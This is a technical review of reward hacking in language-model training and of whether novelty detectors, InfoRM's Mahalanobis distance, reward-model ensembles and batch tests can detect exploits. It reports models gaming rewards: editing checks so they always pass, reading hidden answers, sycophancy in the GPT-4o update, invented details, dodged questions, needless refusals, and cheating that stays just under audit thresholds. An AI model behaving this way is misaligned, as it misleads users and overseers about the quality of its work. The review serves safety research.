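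*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The high ratings don't prove that anyone believed the claims. Paltering would be especially hard to catch by checking facts, since each statement may be true.

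### The GPT-4o update

An example from a released product, without the artificial setup, is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

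The update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test specifically for sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", although some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because user tests were positive, a decision it later called wrong. It recognised the problem after two days of monitoring usage and user feedback. Its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

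The answers passed a short user test but didn't satisfy every experienced tester. The problem may have been easier to notice across many answers, since a single supportive answer looks normal until every idea gets the same support. None of the checks OpenAI describes measured how unusual the answers were compared with the earlier model's, so the case doesn't show whether a novelty detector would have flagged them.

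### Many recorded exploits are crude

Many known exploits are obvious to anyone who looks at them. Wen and colleagues describe most earlier examples as easy to spot. In one, a summarisation model trained against a simple word-overlap score produced barely readable text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites cases from the evaluator METR in which leading models used visible tests, copied cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their programs. Quan and colleagues include a case in which a model could edit the program that checked its work and replaced the check with one that always passed.

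These examples are evidence that reward exploits are not always subtle. They are weaker evidence of what share of exploits is crude, because researchers can only record the exploits they notice. Some of the collections also contain exploits that researchers deliberately prompted models to produce.

An exploit that is obvious to a reader may still be close to the training data in a detector's feature space. For example, a check that always passes can be one short, valid line of code of a kind found in many ordinary programs. In another case from Quan and colleagues, a model playing the word game Wordle read the answer from a file, then made up plausible guesses leading to it. The file access is obvious in the full record of its actions, but the guesses alone look like a normal game.

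## How far optimisation moves answers from the reference model

Collections of known exploits don't show how common subtle ones are, but we can also estimate how far optimisation moves a model's answers from the reference model's. For best-of-n sampling, a short calculation gives a limit on this distance. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, so the evidence has to come from training runs.

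### Best-of-n sampling

Assume that no two answers to a given prompt get the same proxy score. Each answer then has a rank u, which is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. An answer at rank 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of them. If each answer is improbable, the ranks of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Best-of-n keeps the highest of n such ranks. The calculation, which builds on Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, has three steps:

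1. The kept answer has a rank of at most u only if all n draws do, and the probability of that is uⁿ.
2. The slope of uⁿ is n·u^(n−1), so an answer at rank u becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. This factor is never more than n.
3. The average of ln u over the kept answers is −1/n, so averaging the logarithm of the factor gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n.

Best-of-n sampling with n = 16 makes the top answer 16 times as likely and an answer of middling rank about 2,000 times less likely. The usual formula for the KL divergence gives ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the true divergence never exceeds this formula, although it can be much lower when the model has few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence stays below 0.7 nats for any n.

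The factor n·u^(n−1) rises with the rank u, so the best possible test for whether an answer came from best-of-n is to compare its proxy reward with those of reference answers to the same prompt. Flagging ranks above 0.99 catches 1% of reference answers and 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of best-of-16 answers. The test's AUROC is n/(n+1), the probability that a best-of-n answer outranks a random reference answer.

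| n | KL divergence, in nats | Best possible AUROC | Kept answers flagged when 1% of reference answers are | Smallest reference share of an exploit that fills 20% of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 4% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.98 | 47% | 0.35% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.996 | 92% | 0.09% |

No novelty detector can beat these figures on single answers, whatever features it uses. For n = 16, the AUROC is slightly below 0.98, the maximum that the general bound on overlapping distributions allows.

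Even the ideal test can't distinguish an exploit from a real improvement. If a flattering answer and a more accurate one have the same rank, selection makes both more likely by the same factor, so the test gives the same result for both. At n = 256, the test detects most kept answers, but it detects only that their scores are high.

However, these limits apply to kept answers as a whole, and a particular kind of exploit may still be easy to detect. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of gibberish once in 10,000 answers, and the reward model always ranks it first. Best-of-16 would then return it in about 16 of every 10,000 answers. A detector that recognised this gibberish as unusual could catch every case with almost no false alarms.

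Such an exploit would still be rare after selection. A kind of answer that makes up a share p of the reference model's output makes up at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the kept answers. The last column of the table gives the smallest p that would let an exploit become common. If an exploit fills a fifth of best-of-16 answers, the reference model must already have produced it at least 1.4% of the time. So common exploits must already be fairly ordinary in the reference model's output when n is modest, but not when n is in the hundreds.

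### What a KL divergence allows

Reinforcement learning has no cap like n. If a kind of answer has share p under the reference model and share q after training, the KL divergence must be at least

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If the optimised model's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.84 nats, an exploit that appears in half of its answers must have appeared in at least 0.6% of the reference model's answers. At 10 nats, the exploit could have been as rare as one answer in two billion. But harmless changes of style can also produce a divergence of 10 nats, so the divergence alone doesn't show whether the model's exploits are close to the reference model's usual answers or far from them.

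### Garbled summaries and over-optimisation curves

Early experiments optimised models far enough for the damage to be obvious. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with penalties of varying strength for drifting from the reference model. People then compared the results with summaries written by the posters themselves. Light optimisation improved the models' summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

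The published samples come from a model 250 nats from the reference model. For a 48-token summary, which is roughly the task's limit, that is more than 5 nats per token. One summary describes a man who "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Many of the others repeat the same misspelling and end with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still give the rough gist of the post, but they are easy to tell apart from ordinary ones.

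The same researchers also found a much subtler weakness. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories without asking for advice, the smaller of two reward models scored a summary higher about 66% of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The larger model usually scored the original higher. The pleas in the garbled summaries may come from a similar bias, taken much further. If so, the same exploit can start near ordinary answers and move far from them as training continues.

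Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve. They used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people and trained smaller proxies on its choices. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold reward rises, peaks and falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and all the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

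Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did to reach the same gold reward. They also found that penalising this drift didn't increase the gold reward at a given KL distance. The penalty acted much like stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They propose two main causes for the gap between proxy and gold reward, and these have opposite implications for novelty detection. One is ordinary error in the proxy. If the true quality and the error are independent and Gaussian, the real share of each point gained is

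variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

With equal variances, half the gain is not real, even if every answer looks normal. The other cause is the shift away from the kind of answers the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues expect this shift to be the main reason gold reward eventually falls. If they are right, a novelty detector is most likely to work during the most harmful stage and unlikely to work before it.

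*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes over-optimisation as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Recent training runs

In more recent runs with a standard drift penalty, the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model against reward models from each family, and used two larger reward models to supply the gold reward. The proxy reward kept rising, and by the end the gold reward didn't support 41% to 66% of that gain. Wang and colleagues credit the drift penalty with preventing a collapse, and an exploratory run with a weaker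 penalty lost more gold reward.

They also tested what the models had learned to do, using questions about things that don't exist, such as invented studies and towns, and ordinary factual questions:

| Behaviour | Model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents details, trained with the Qwen reward model | Qwen | 83% | 97% |
| | Llama | 95% | 100% |
| Leaves a factual question unanswered, trained with the Llama reward model | Qwen | 10% | 67% |
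| | Llama | 21% | 98% |

The reference model already invents details in most of its answers, so these exploits are near its distribution. A detector that recognised every invented detail would have an AUROC of at most 0.57 for telling the trained model's answers from the reference model's.

The share of questions left unanswered changed much more. A detector that recognised non-answers perfectly would have an AUROC of up to 0.89, but for Llama it would also flag 21% of the reference model's answers. The trained models typically explained how to look up the answer. If the reference models avoided questions in other ways, a detector might use that difference to do better than these figures.

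Other changes were easy to see. Average answer length rose from 218 to 847 tokens in the combination where it grew most. Length accounted for only 14% to 30% of the unsupported reward, depending on the combination. Length and the habits that simple rules could remove, such as heavy formatting and lists of resources, together accounted for at most half. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported reward in one reinforcement learning combination but none under best-of-n, so reinforcement learning produced a habit that selection alone had not favoured.

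These models had fewer than two billion parameters. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba studied a model with 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At each position in the trained model's answers, the team compared its next-token predictions with those of the original model. The predictions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, which has no penalty for drift from the original model.

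Where the predictions differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions more widely.

Replacing a few tokens made the original model much more accurate. When it answered mathematics competition problems with about 38 tokens per answer taken from the SimpleRL model, its accuracy rose from 8% to more than 25%, about the SimpleRL model's level. Taking about 280 tokens per answer from the DAPO model raised accuracy from 8% to more than 44%.

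A detector that averages over a whole answer would dilute changes like these, but they can add up. If each of 280 tokens became e times as likely, the total change would be 280 nats, more than the 250 for the garbled summaries. A developer with both models could then compare the total probability each gives an answer and tell which model probably generated it, even though nearly every token looks ordinary. This comparison wouldn't show whether the answer was an exploit, and the changes the team studied made answers more accurate.

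Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, suggest a reason for such small changes. They found that when many models could solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends towards the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original. Supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. If the same tendency applies to exploits, training should tend towards a near exploit over a far one that earns the same reward. Their experiments concerned learning tasks, so this is an extrapolation.

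### Heavy-tailed reward error

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that exploits are near. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. The error is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve:

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the reference model's reward is heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. When the heavy tail comes from error in the reward and true quality is light-tailed, that model's answers may be no better than the reference model's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

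The proof works by moving a little probability onto answers with extremely high scores. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so that one reference answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. Raising the share of such answers to 0.5% adds at least 5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.07 nats. With errors above a million, a share of 0.0005% gives the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0001 nats.

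This doesn't work when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), answers with errors above 1,000 are so improbable that making them 0.5% of the output requires a divergence of about 5 nats from the reference model. Using more extreme errors doesn't reduce that divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

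The heavy-tailed case is less worrying for novelty detection than it sounds. The new model is very close to the reference model on average, so a developer who watched only the KL divergence would see almost nothing. But its exploits are answers that the reference model would write once in a billion times or less, and their rewards are so far outside the normal range that a simple limit on the reward would catch them.

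Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were approximately Gaussian. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference model while raising the average score by about 0.02.

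Better searches can find much higher scores. On another reward model, for example, gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answers. But whether a tail is heavy depends on how quickly the probability falls as the score rises, so high scores alone don't make it heavy. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

The assumption that error and quality are independent is probably false too. If light-tailed errors were independent of quality, Gao and colleagues should not have seen gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike.

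### Whether fixing crude exploits leaves subtle ones

Developers fix the exploits they notice, which may leave the subtle ones behind. Suppose 90 of 100 exploits are crude and 10 are subtle, and a filter removes 95% of the crude ones and 30% of the subtle ones. About 4.5 crude and 7 subtle exploits remain, so the subtle share rises from 10% to 61% without any change in the model's behaviour. Further training then rewards the remaining exploits.

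Developers filter in this way. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that earned reward on programming tasks by finding the official fix in a project's version history or copying code from another directory, so the developers deleted the history and the spare copies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a second model examined every submission that passed its tests and gave zero reward to those it classified as exploits.

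There is less evidence that the remaining exploits are subtler. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a language model judged recorded terminal exploits. Rewriting the agents' reasoning to remove mentions of cheating reduced detection most for the exploits that look most like legitimate work. A filter would therefore tend to miss those, but the effect was small. Even in the two worst categories, AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.04.

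The most direct evidence comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), in which Liu, Mou and colleagues trained a model to propose strategies under simulated regulations in areas such as finance and immigration. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a rule to close it, and any later strategy that broke the rule earned nothing. The model kept finding loopholes, and they report that these became "increasingly subtle and harder-to-detect". The new rules often blocked one version of a strategy but left its underlying mechanism intact. However, "subtle" here means hard to recognise as a loophole, and a strategy can be subtle in this sense without being close to the reference model's usual answers.

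Wang and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect with a numerical threshold. In some runs, they audited any answer that one reward model scored much higher than another did, and penalised it if the gold reward didn't support the higher score. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which they call a first sign that models learn to avoid a predictable check. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why a penalty for detected cheating can favour concealed cheating, which is that this happens whenever concealment loses less reward than the penalty would take away.

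Some countermeasures don't select for subtle exploits. For example, deleting a project's version history stops a model from copying the official fix, however well it would have disguised the copy. Selection for subtlety should be strongest where developers judge the outputs but leave the opportunity to cheat in place.

How far answers move from the reference model also depends on who or what judges them, because the exploits that survive are the ones the filter misses. If people do the filtering, the remaining exploits will be convincing to people but may still look unusual in a model's internal representation. A novelty detector could then catch some of them, unless developers had already used it as the filter. If training gave zero reward to every answer the detector flagged, the remaining exploits would be close to the reference model by the detector's own measure, and it could no longer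 find them.

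## What novelty scores register when a reward model is exploited

Miao and colleagues ran the most direct test of a novelty detector on reward exploits. They trained language models against reward models, had GPT-4 identify the exploits among the resulting answers, and measured how far those exploits lay from the reference model's answers. The exploits stood out clearly, but only when the distance was measured inside InfoRM, a reward model with an unusual design.

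### How InfoRM compresses an answer

An ordinary reward model represents an answer with thousands of internal features and computes its score directly from them. InfoRM inserts a narrow stage, called an information bottleneck, before the score:

1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer and produces its usual features.
2. One more layer converts the features into 128 or 256 means and the same number of standard deviations.
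3. The model draws one random number from each of the Gaussians these describe. This list of numbers, s, is the compressed representation.
4. A small network converts s into the reward.

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training maximises

log σ(r_w − r_l) − β · (KL_w + KL_l),

where σ(r_w − r_l) is the Bradley–Terry probability that people choose w over l, and KL_w is the KL divergence of answer w's Gaussians from standard ones with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term improves the prediction of people's choices, and the second makes information costly. If a feature moves one of the means from 0 to 2, it adds 2 nats to the divergence, or a cost of 0.2 at β = 0.1, the setting that worked best. Training should therefore keep a feature only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs.

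This compression could help novelty detection by removing irrelevant variation that would otherwise dilute a small difference, but it could also remove the difference itself. If people chose answers with invented citations as often as answers with real ones, telling the two apart wouldn't help InfoRM predict choices, so training would tend to discard the difference, as in the label blindness theorem. Excessive caution should be easier to detect, because people do respond to caution and the representation has to record it.

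### From a distance to a share of outliers

The detector flags an answer if the Mahalanobis distance between its representation and those of the reference model's answers is improbably large. If the reference representations are Gaussian and have K numbers each, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of K squared independent standard Gaussian variables. The detector uses this distribution to compute a p-value for each answer. Miao and colleagues call the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01 the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

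With K = 128, ordinary answers have an average d² of 128, and the threshold is about 168. Exploits that shift the representation by 3 standard deviations in one direction have an average d² of only 137, so the test would flag about 4% of them, compared with 1% of ordinary answers. It would flag more than 99% of exploits that shift the representation by 10 standard deviations.

Miao and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), each on 15 datasets. In every test, exploits had much larger distances than the optimised models' other answers, which stayed close to the reference answers. MOP was low early in training and rose sharply later. With a standard reward model, answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. On Llama2, stopping training when MOP rose gave better results than the usual penalty for drift.

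In a comparison on one model and dataset, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the exploits from other answers. With Euclidean distance, the two groups overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which reference answers vary little, so the exploits probably differed mainly along those directions.

Detection also depended on the choice of reward model. In a standard reward model's representation, the outliers were scattered, and some weren't exploits. An earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), had already reported this and warned that the detector may not work on reward models without a bottleneck. A developer who uses a standard reward model would therefore have to train a second one with a bottleneck just for monitoring.

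The separation may also look cleaner than it would be in practice. The evidence consists of plots, which don't give an error rate at a particular threshold. Miao and colleagues also apply an extra mapping to the representations that makes exploits easier to distinguish, and they remove the most unusual reference answers so that the rest fit a Gaussian better. Some ordinary answers would resemble the removed ones, so the false alarm rate could be well above the nominal 1%. A developer could measure the actual rate on unfiltered reference answers.

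### What GPT-4 counted as an exploit

The labels limit the result more than the statistics do. GPT-4 was prompted to mark an answer as an exploit if it severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive concern about safety, or strayed extensively from the question. Most readers would notice the problems in two of the published examples. One answer correctly describes soil for cacti and wishes the reader luck, then starts a new set of instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. The other answers a question about odd Christmas traditions and ends with a long series of good wishes.

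The prompt doesn't mention flattery, invented citations or a false step in an otherwise sound argument, so GPT-4 would probably have labelled answers with these flaws normal. The answers it labelled normal mostly lay close to the reference answers, so if any were subtle exploits, the detector mostly missed them. Nobody counted the subtle exploits, and there may have been few or none. The experiment shows that crude exploits can be far from ordinary answers in a suitable representation, but it doesn't show where subtle ones lie.

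It does qualify the expectation that padding stays close to ordinary answers, since severe padding was an outlier in InfoRM.

Some of the clearest outliers came from language models trained against a standard reward model, with InfoRM used only to detect outliers. When InfoRM supplied the reward itself, there were far fewer outliers, and GPT-4 also labelled fewer answers as exploits. This is encouraging, but InfoRM may be worse at revealing exploits of its own errors. If it treats an invented case as real, that error raises the reward and also makes the answer look normal.

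### Penalising the distance

Miao and colleagues also used the distance during training. Their method, IBL regularisation, reduces an answer's reward by γ times its Mahalanobis distance, and γ = 0.1 worked best. A model can change its wording freely as long as the answer's compressed representation stays near those of the reference answers, whereas a KL penalty restricts the choice of each token.

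They justify the penalty as caution about the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features in s, and the true weights could lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around the estimated ones. The lowest possible reward is then the estimated reward minus a multiple of a Mahalanobis distance. The proof assumes that the answers in the comparison data come from the same distribution as the reference model's answers. In the experiments, the comparisons came from datasets published by Anthropic, while the reference models were trained on a separate collection of conversations, so the assumption could hold only roughly.

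The penalty helped most where exploits remained. For Llama2 on prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the penalised model's answer 39% of the time and the unpenalised model's 16%, with the rest ties. On a set of general instructions, the figures were 29% and 28%. After training with the penalty, a low MOP is weaker evidence that exploits are gone, because the penalty trains the model to keep its answers within the detector's normal range.

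*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by several of the same researchers, proposes a signal from the language model itself. As exploitation increased, the total size of the numbers in the model's final hidden state fell, and its answers depended less on the prompt. This signal might reveal generic padding or refusals. Flattery tailored to the user's essay depends heavily on the prompt, so it might not produce the same signal.

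### Energy scores

Some developers can see only a reward model's final scores. For that case, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the energy score, a standard novelty score for classifiers. For two answers to a prompt with rewards r₀ and r₁, it is

S = −log(e^r₀ + e^r₁),

and a high value marks the pair as unfamiliar. They tested it on a reward model for English summaries by translating the texts into French, Spanish and German. AUROC was 0.63 when only the prompts were translated, 0.73 for the answers and 0.77 for both.

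They also scrambled texts by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random. Heavy scrambling of the answers lowered both the reward model's accuracy and its confidence. With mild scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. Translated answers had a similar effect. The model's confidence was therefore least useful as a warning when the changes were small.

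Translation and scrambling are not reward exploits. An exploit raises the reward, which lowers the energy score and makes the pair of answers look more familiar. If both answers have a reward of 1, the score is −1.7. If an exploit with a reward of 6 replaces one of them, the score falls to −6.0. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 would look like the most familiar text, unless the detector also flagged unusually low scores.

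The absolute level of a reward can also be arbitrary. Adding the same constant to the reward for every answer to a prompt leaves all predicted choices unchanged but shifts the energy score by that constant. LeVine and colleagues avoided distances in internal features because many reward models give users only a score. Miao and colleagues later used internal features, which can reveal an unusual answer whether its reward is high or low.

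### Disagreement between reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough early test. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from different random starting points and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models.

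The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons but diverged under optimisation. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Combining five models therefore helped. In best-of-n tests on summaries, judged by a larger reward model, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately.

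The researchers then found five exploits that all the ensemble members favoured. On a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer sequences from the original post. On a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduces the risk of error.

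Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all make. Suppose five reward models all overrate lists by 2 points, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their scores reduces that standard deviation to about 0.45 but leaves the 2-point error unchanged. The models disagree as much on lists as on ordinary prose, so their disagreement doesn't reveal the shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this problem may worsen far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An ensemble could therefore miss exploits far from the training data as well as those near it.

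*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training against it converges to the result of training on the members' average reward, so any bias they share remains. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shared error. An error that raises the score of every answer to a prompt equally is harmless, because selection compares answers to the same prompt. But if the error depends on the answer, as with a preference for lists, it remains exploitable no matter how many similar models a developer adds.

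The list format also shows why testing single answers can be a mistake. Since 8% of answers in the preference data are lists, one more list is hardly suspicious. Even a perfect list detector would distinguish the optimised model's answers from those in the preference data with an AUROC of only 0.71. But among 20 answers, the number of lists would rise from about two in the preference data to about ten from the optimised model.

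### The missing measurement

No published study appears to report a novelty detector's AUROC for distinguishing exploiting answers from honest ones matched by prompt, length and style. That result would be the most direct test of the pessimistic argument.

The closest match is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names similar to "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 similar to "Bob". They fitted the detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, which served as normal data, then tested whether the detectors could separate the two behaviours on hard questions with new names. The basic design comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which also used the Mahalanobis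 distance.

Detectors that could also use unlabelled test questions did best, with average AUROCs of 0.79 on Llama and up to 0.94 on Mistral. On Llama, however, the averages for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked well on every model and task.

Two further results show how hard such scores are to interpret. On Llama, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.81 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, and 0.77 where they gave different answers, so it was not detecting wrong answers. It may have been picking up how the model reached an answer, or just the kind of name in the prompt. Detection was easier on most tasks in the older version of the test, which used only two names. This suggests that detectors had partly learned to recognise the name.

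These models also learned their faulty rules from labelled examples, with no reward to exploit. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) comes closer to reward exploitation. It tests whether detectors can separate cases where the outcome was actually good from cases where tampering only made the measurements look good.

Researchers already have some of the data for a direct test. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, released 173,561 recorded attempts at programming problems, including honest attempts and shortcuts on the same problem. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares 500 sound answers with 500 exploits that have similarly high rewards. Both papers evaluate detectors trained to recognise exploits. Fitting a Mahalanobis distance to only the honest programming attempts would give a first estimate of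 how well novelty scores separate shortcuts from honest code. Many of those shortcuts are crude, though, and where the model could edit the tests, 98% of the shortcuts changed them.

A test on subtle exploits would need pairs in which the exploit actually earns the higher reward. It should also include a classifier trained with labels on the same features, as Balachandran's did, to distinguish a diluted signal from missing information.

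### Testing many outputs together

In the earlier example with 768 features, an exploit that shifts one feature by 3 standard deviations raises the squared distance by 9, while ordinary outputs vary by about 39. Averaging over n outputs reduces that variation to 39/√n. If every output contains the exploit, the average rises by 3 standard errors when

n = (3 × 39.2 / 9)² ≈ 170.

If only 1% of outputs contain the exploit, the average rises by 0.09 instead of 9, and n, the number of outputs needed, is about 1.7 million. Making an exploit ten times rarer multiplies n by a hundred.

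There is a better way to use the same features. A developer can average the 768 features over all the outputs first, then measure how far this average lies from the reference mean. Most of the random variation cancels before the squaring. If the developer already knows which feature to watch, averaging that feature alone is better still. The table shows roughly how many outputs each method needs for a shift of 3 standard errors:

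| Share of outputs with the exploit | Average the distances | Distance of the average | Average the known feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 170 | 13 | 1 |
| 10% | 17,000 | 1,300 | 100 |
| 1% | 1.7 million | 130,000 | 10,000 |

These figures assume independent outputs, unchanged prompts and a precisely known reference mean. With an alarm set at 3 standard errors, the developer would detect the shift about half the time and get a false alarm about once in 740 tests. A company with millions of users could collect even the largest of these samples, but a change in what those users ask could easily produce a shift of the same size.

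*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) avoids the problem of changing prompts by giving both models the same ones. Its test is meant to help customers check whether a company is secretly serving an altered model. The test computes the maximum mean discrepancy, the squared distance between the average features of two samples, as in the table's third column. The version that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

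The test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, using 25 prompts, an average of ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. The alterations included storing the model's weights less precisely and adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin also applied the test to 31 commercial services, and it flagged 11.

This sensitivity makes the test hard to use for finding exploits. It detected the change in Llama-3 8B more than half the time after 42 small training steps on computer code, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. Reinforcement learning would probably trigger it early, whether the answers were getting better or worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a stricter test. With randomness at its minimum, a single token that one model produces and the other never does counts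 as evidence of a change.

Narrower tests check for changes in particular properties. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of psycholinguistic features, which describe a text's language, in two batches. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) scores both models' answers for a chosen behaviour and compares the scores batch by batch. It warns that, because the scoring function is imperfect, changes unrelated to that behaviour may cause a positive result. An earlier paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), judged a whole model by comparing its choices with a trusted agent's over repeated simulations of traffic or COVID policy, then combining the differences into one anomaly score.

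Other batch methods estimate how common something is. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates the share α of AI-written reviews at scientific conferences by finding the mixture

(1 − α) · P + α · Q

that best fits the words in all the reviews, where P is the distribution of words in human reviews and Q the distribution in AI-written ones. It does this because detectors are unreliable on single documents. The same method could estimate the share of flattering answers, but a developer would first need enough examples of flattery to estimate Q.

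A method based on excess vocabulary doesn't need those examples. It projects how often words would have appeared if earlier trends had continued, then uses the excess over that projection to calculate a minimum share of affected texts. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies the method to Korean research and cites an analysis of 1.19 million papers that found AI-associated vocabulary in 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025.

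### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward-driven change that was hard to see in any single answer, because one goblin in a metaphor is harmless and may even be charming. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%.

OpenAI found the pattern by testing for known features, not with a general test for novelty. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in tone, so the company checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Tests on known features need the fewest outputs to detect a pattern.

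With enough data, a search that didn't start from a particular word might also have worked. Suppose "goblin" originally appeared in one answer in 10,000. In 100,000 answers, a rise of 175% would increase the count from about 10 to about 27. The probability of a count of 27 or more without any real change is less than one in 100,000. A developer who tracked 50,000 words of similar frequency would see at least one rise that large by chance in only about one check in three. But the search would also pick up new product names, news events and deliberate changes of style.

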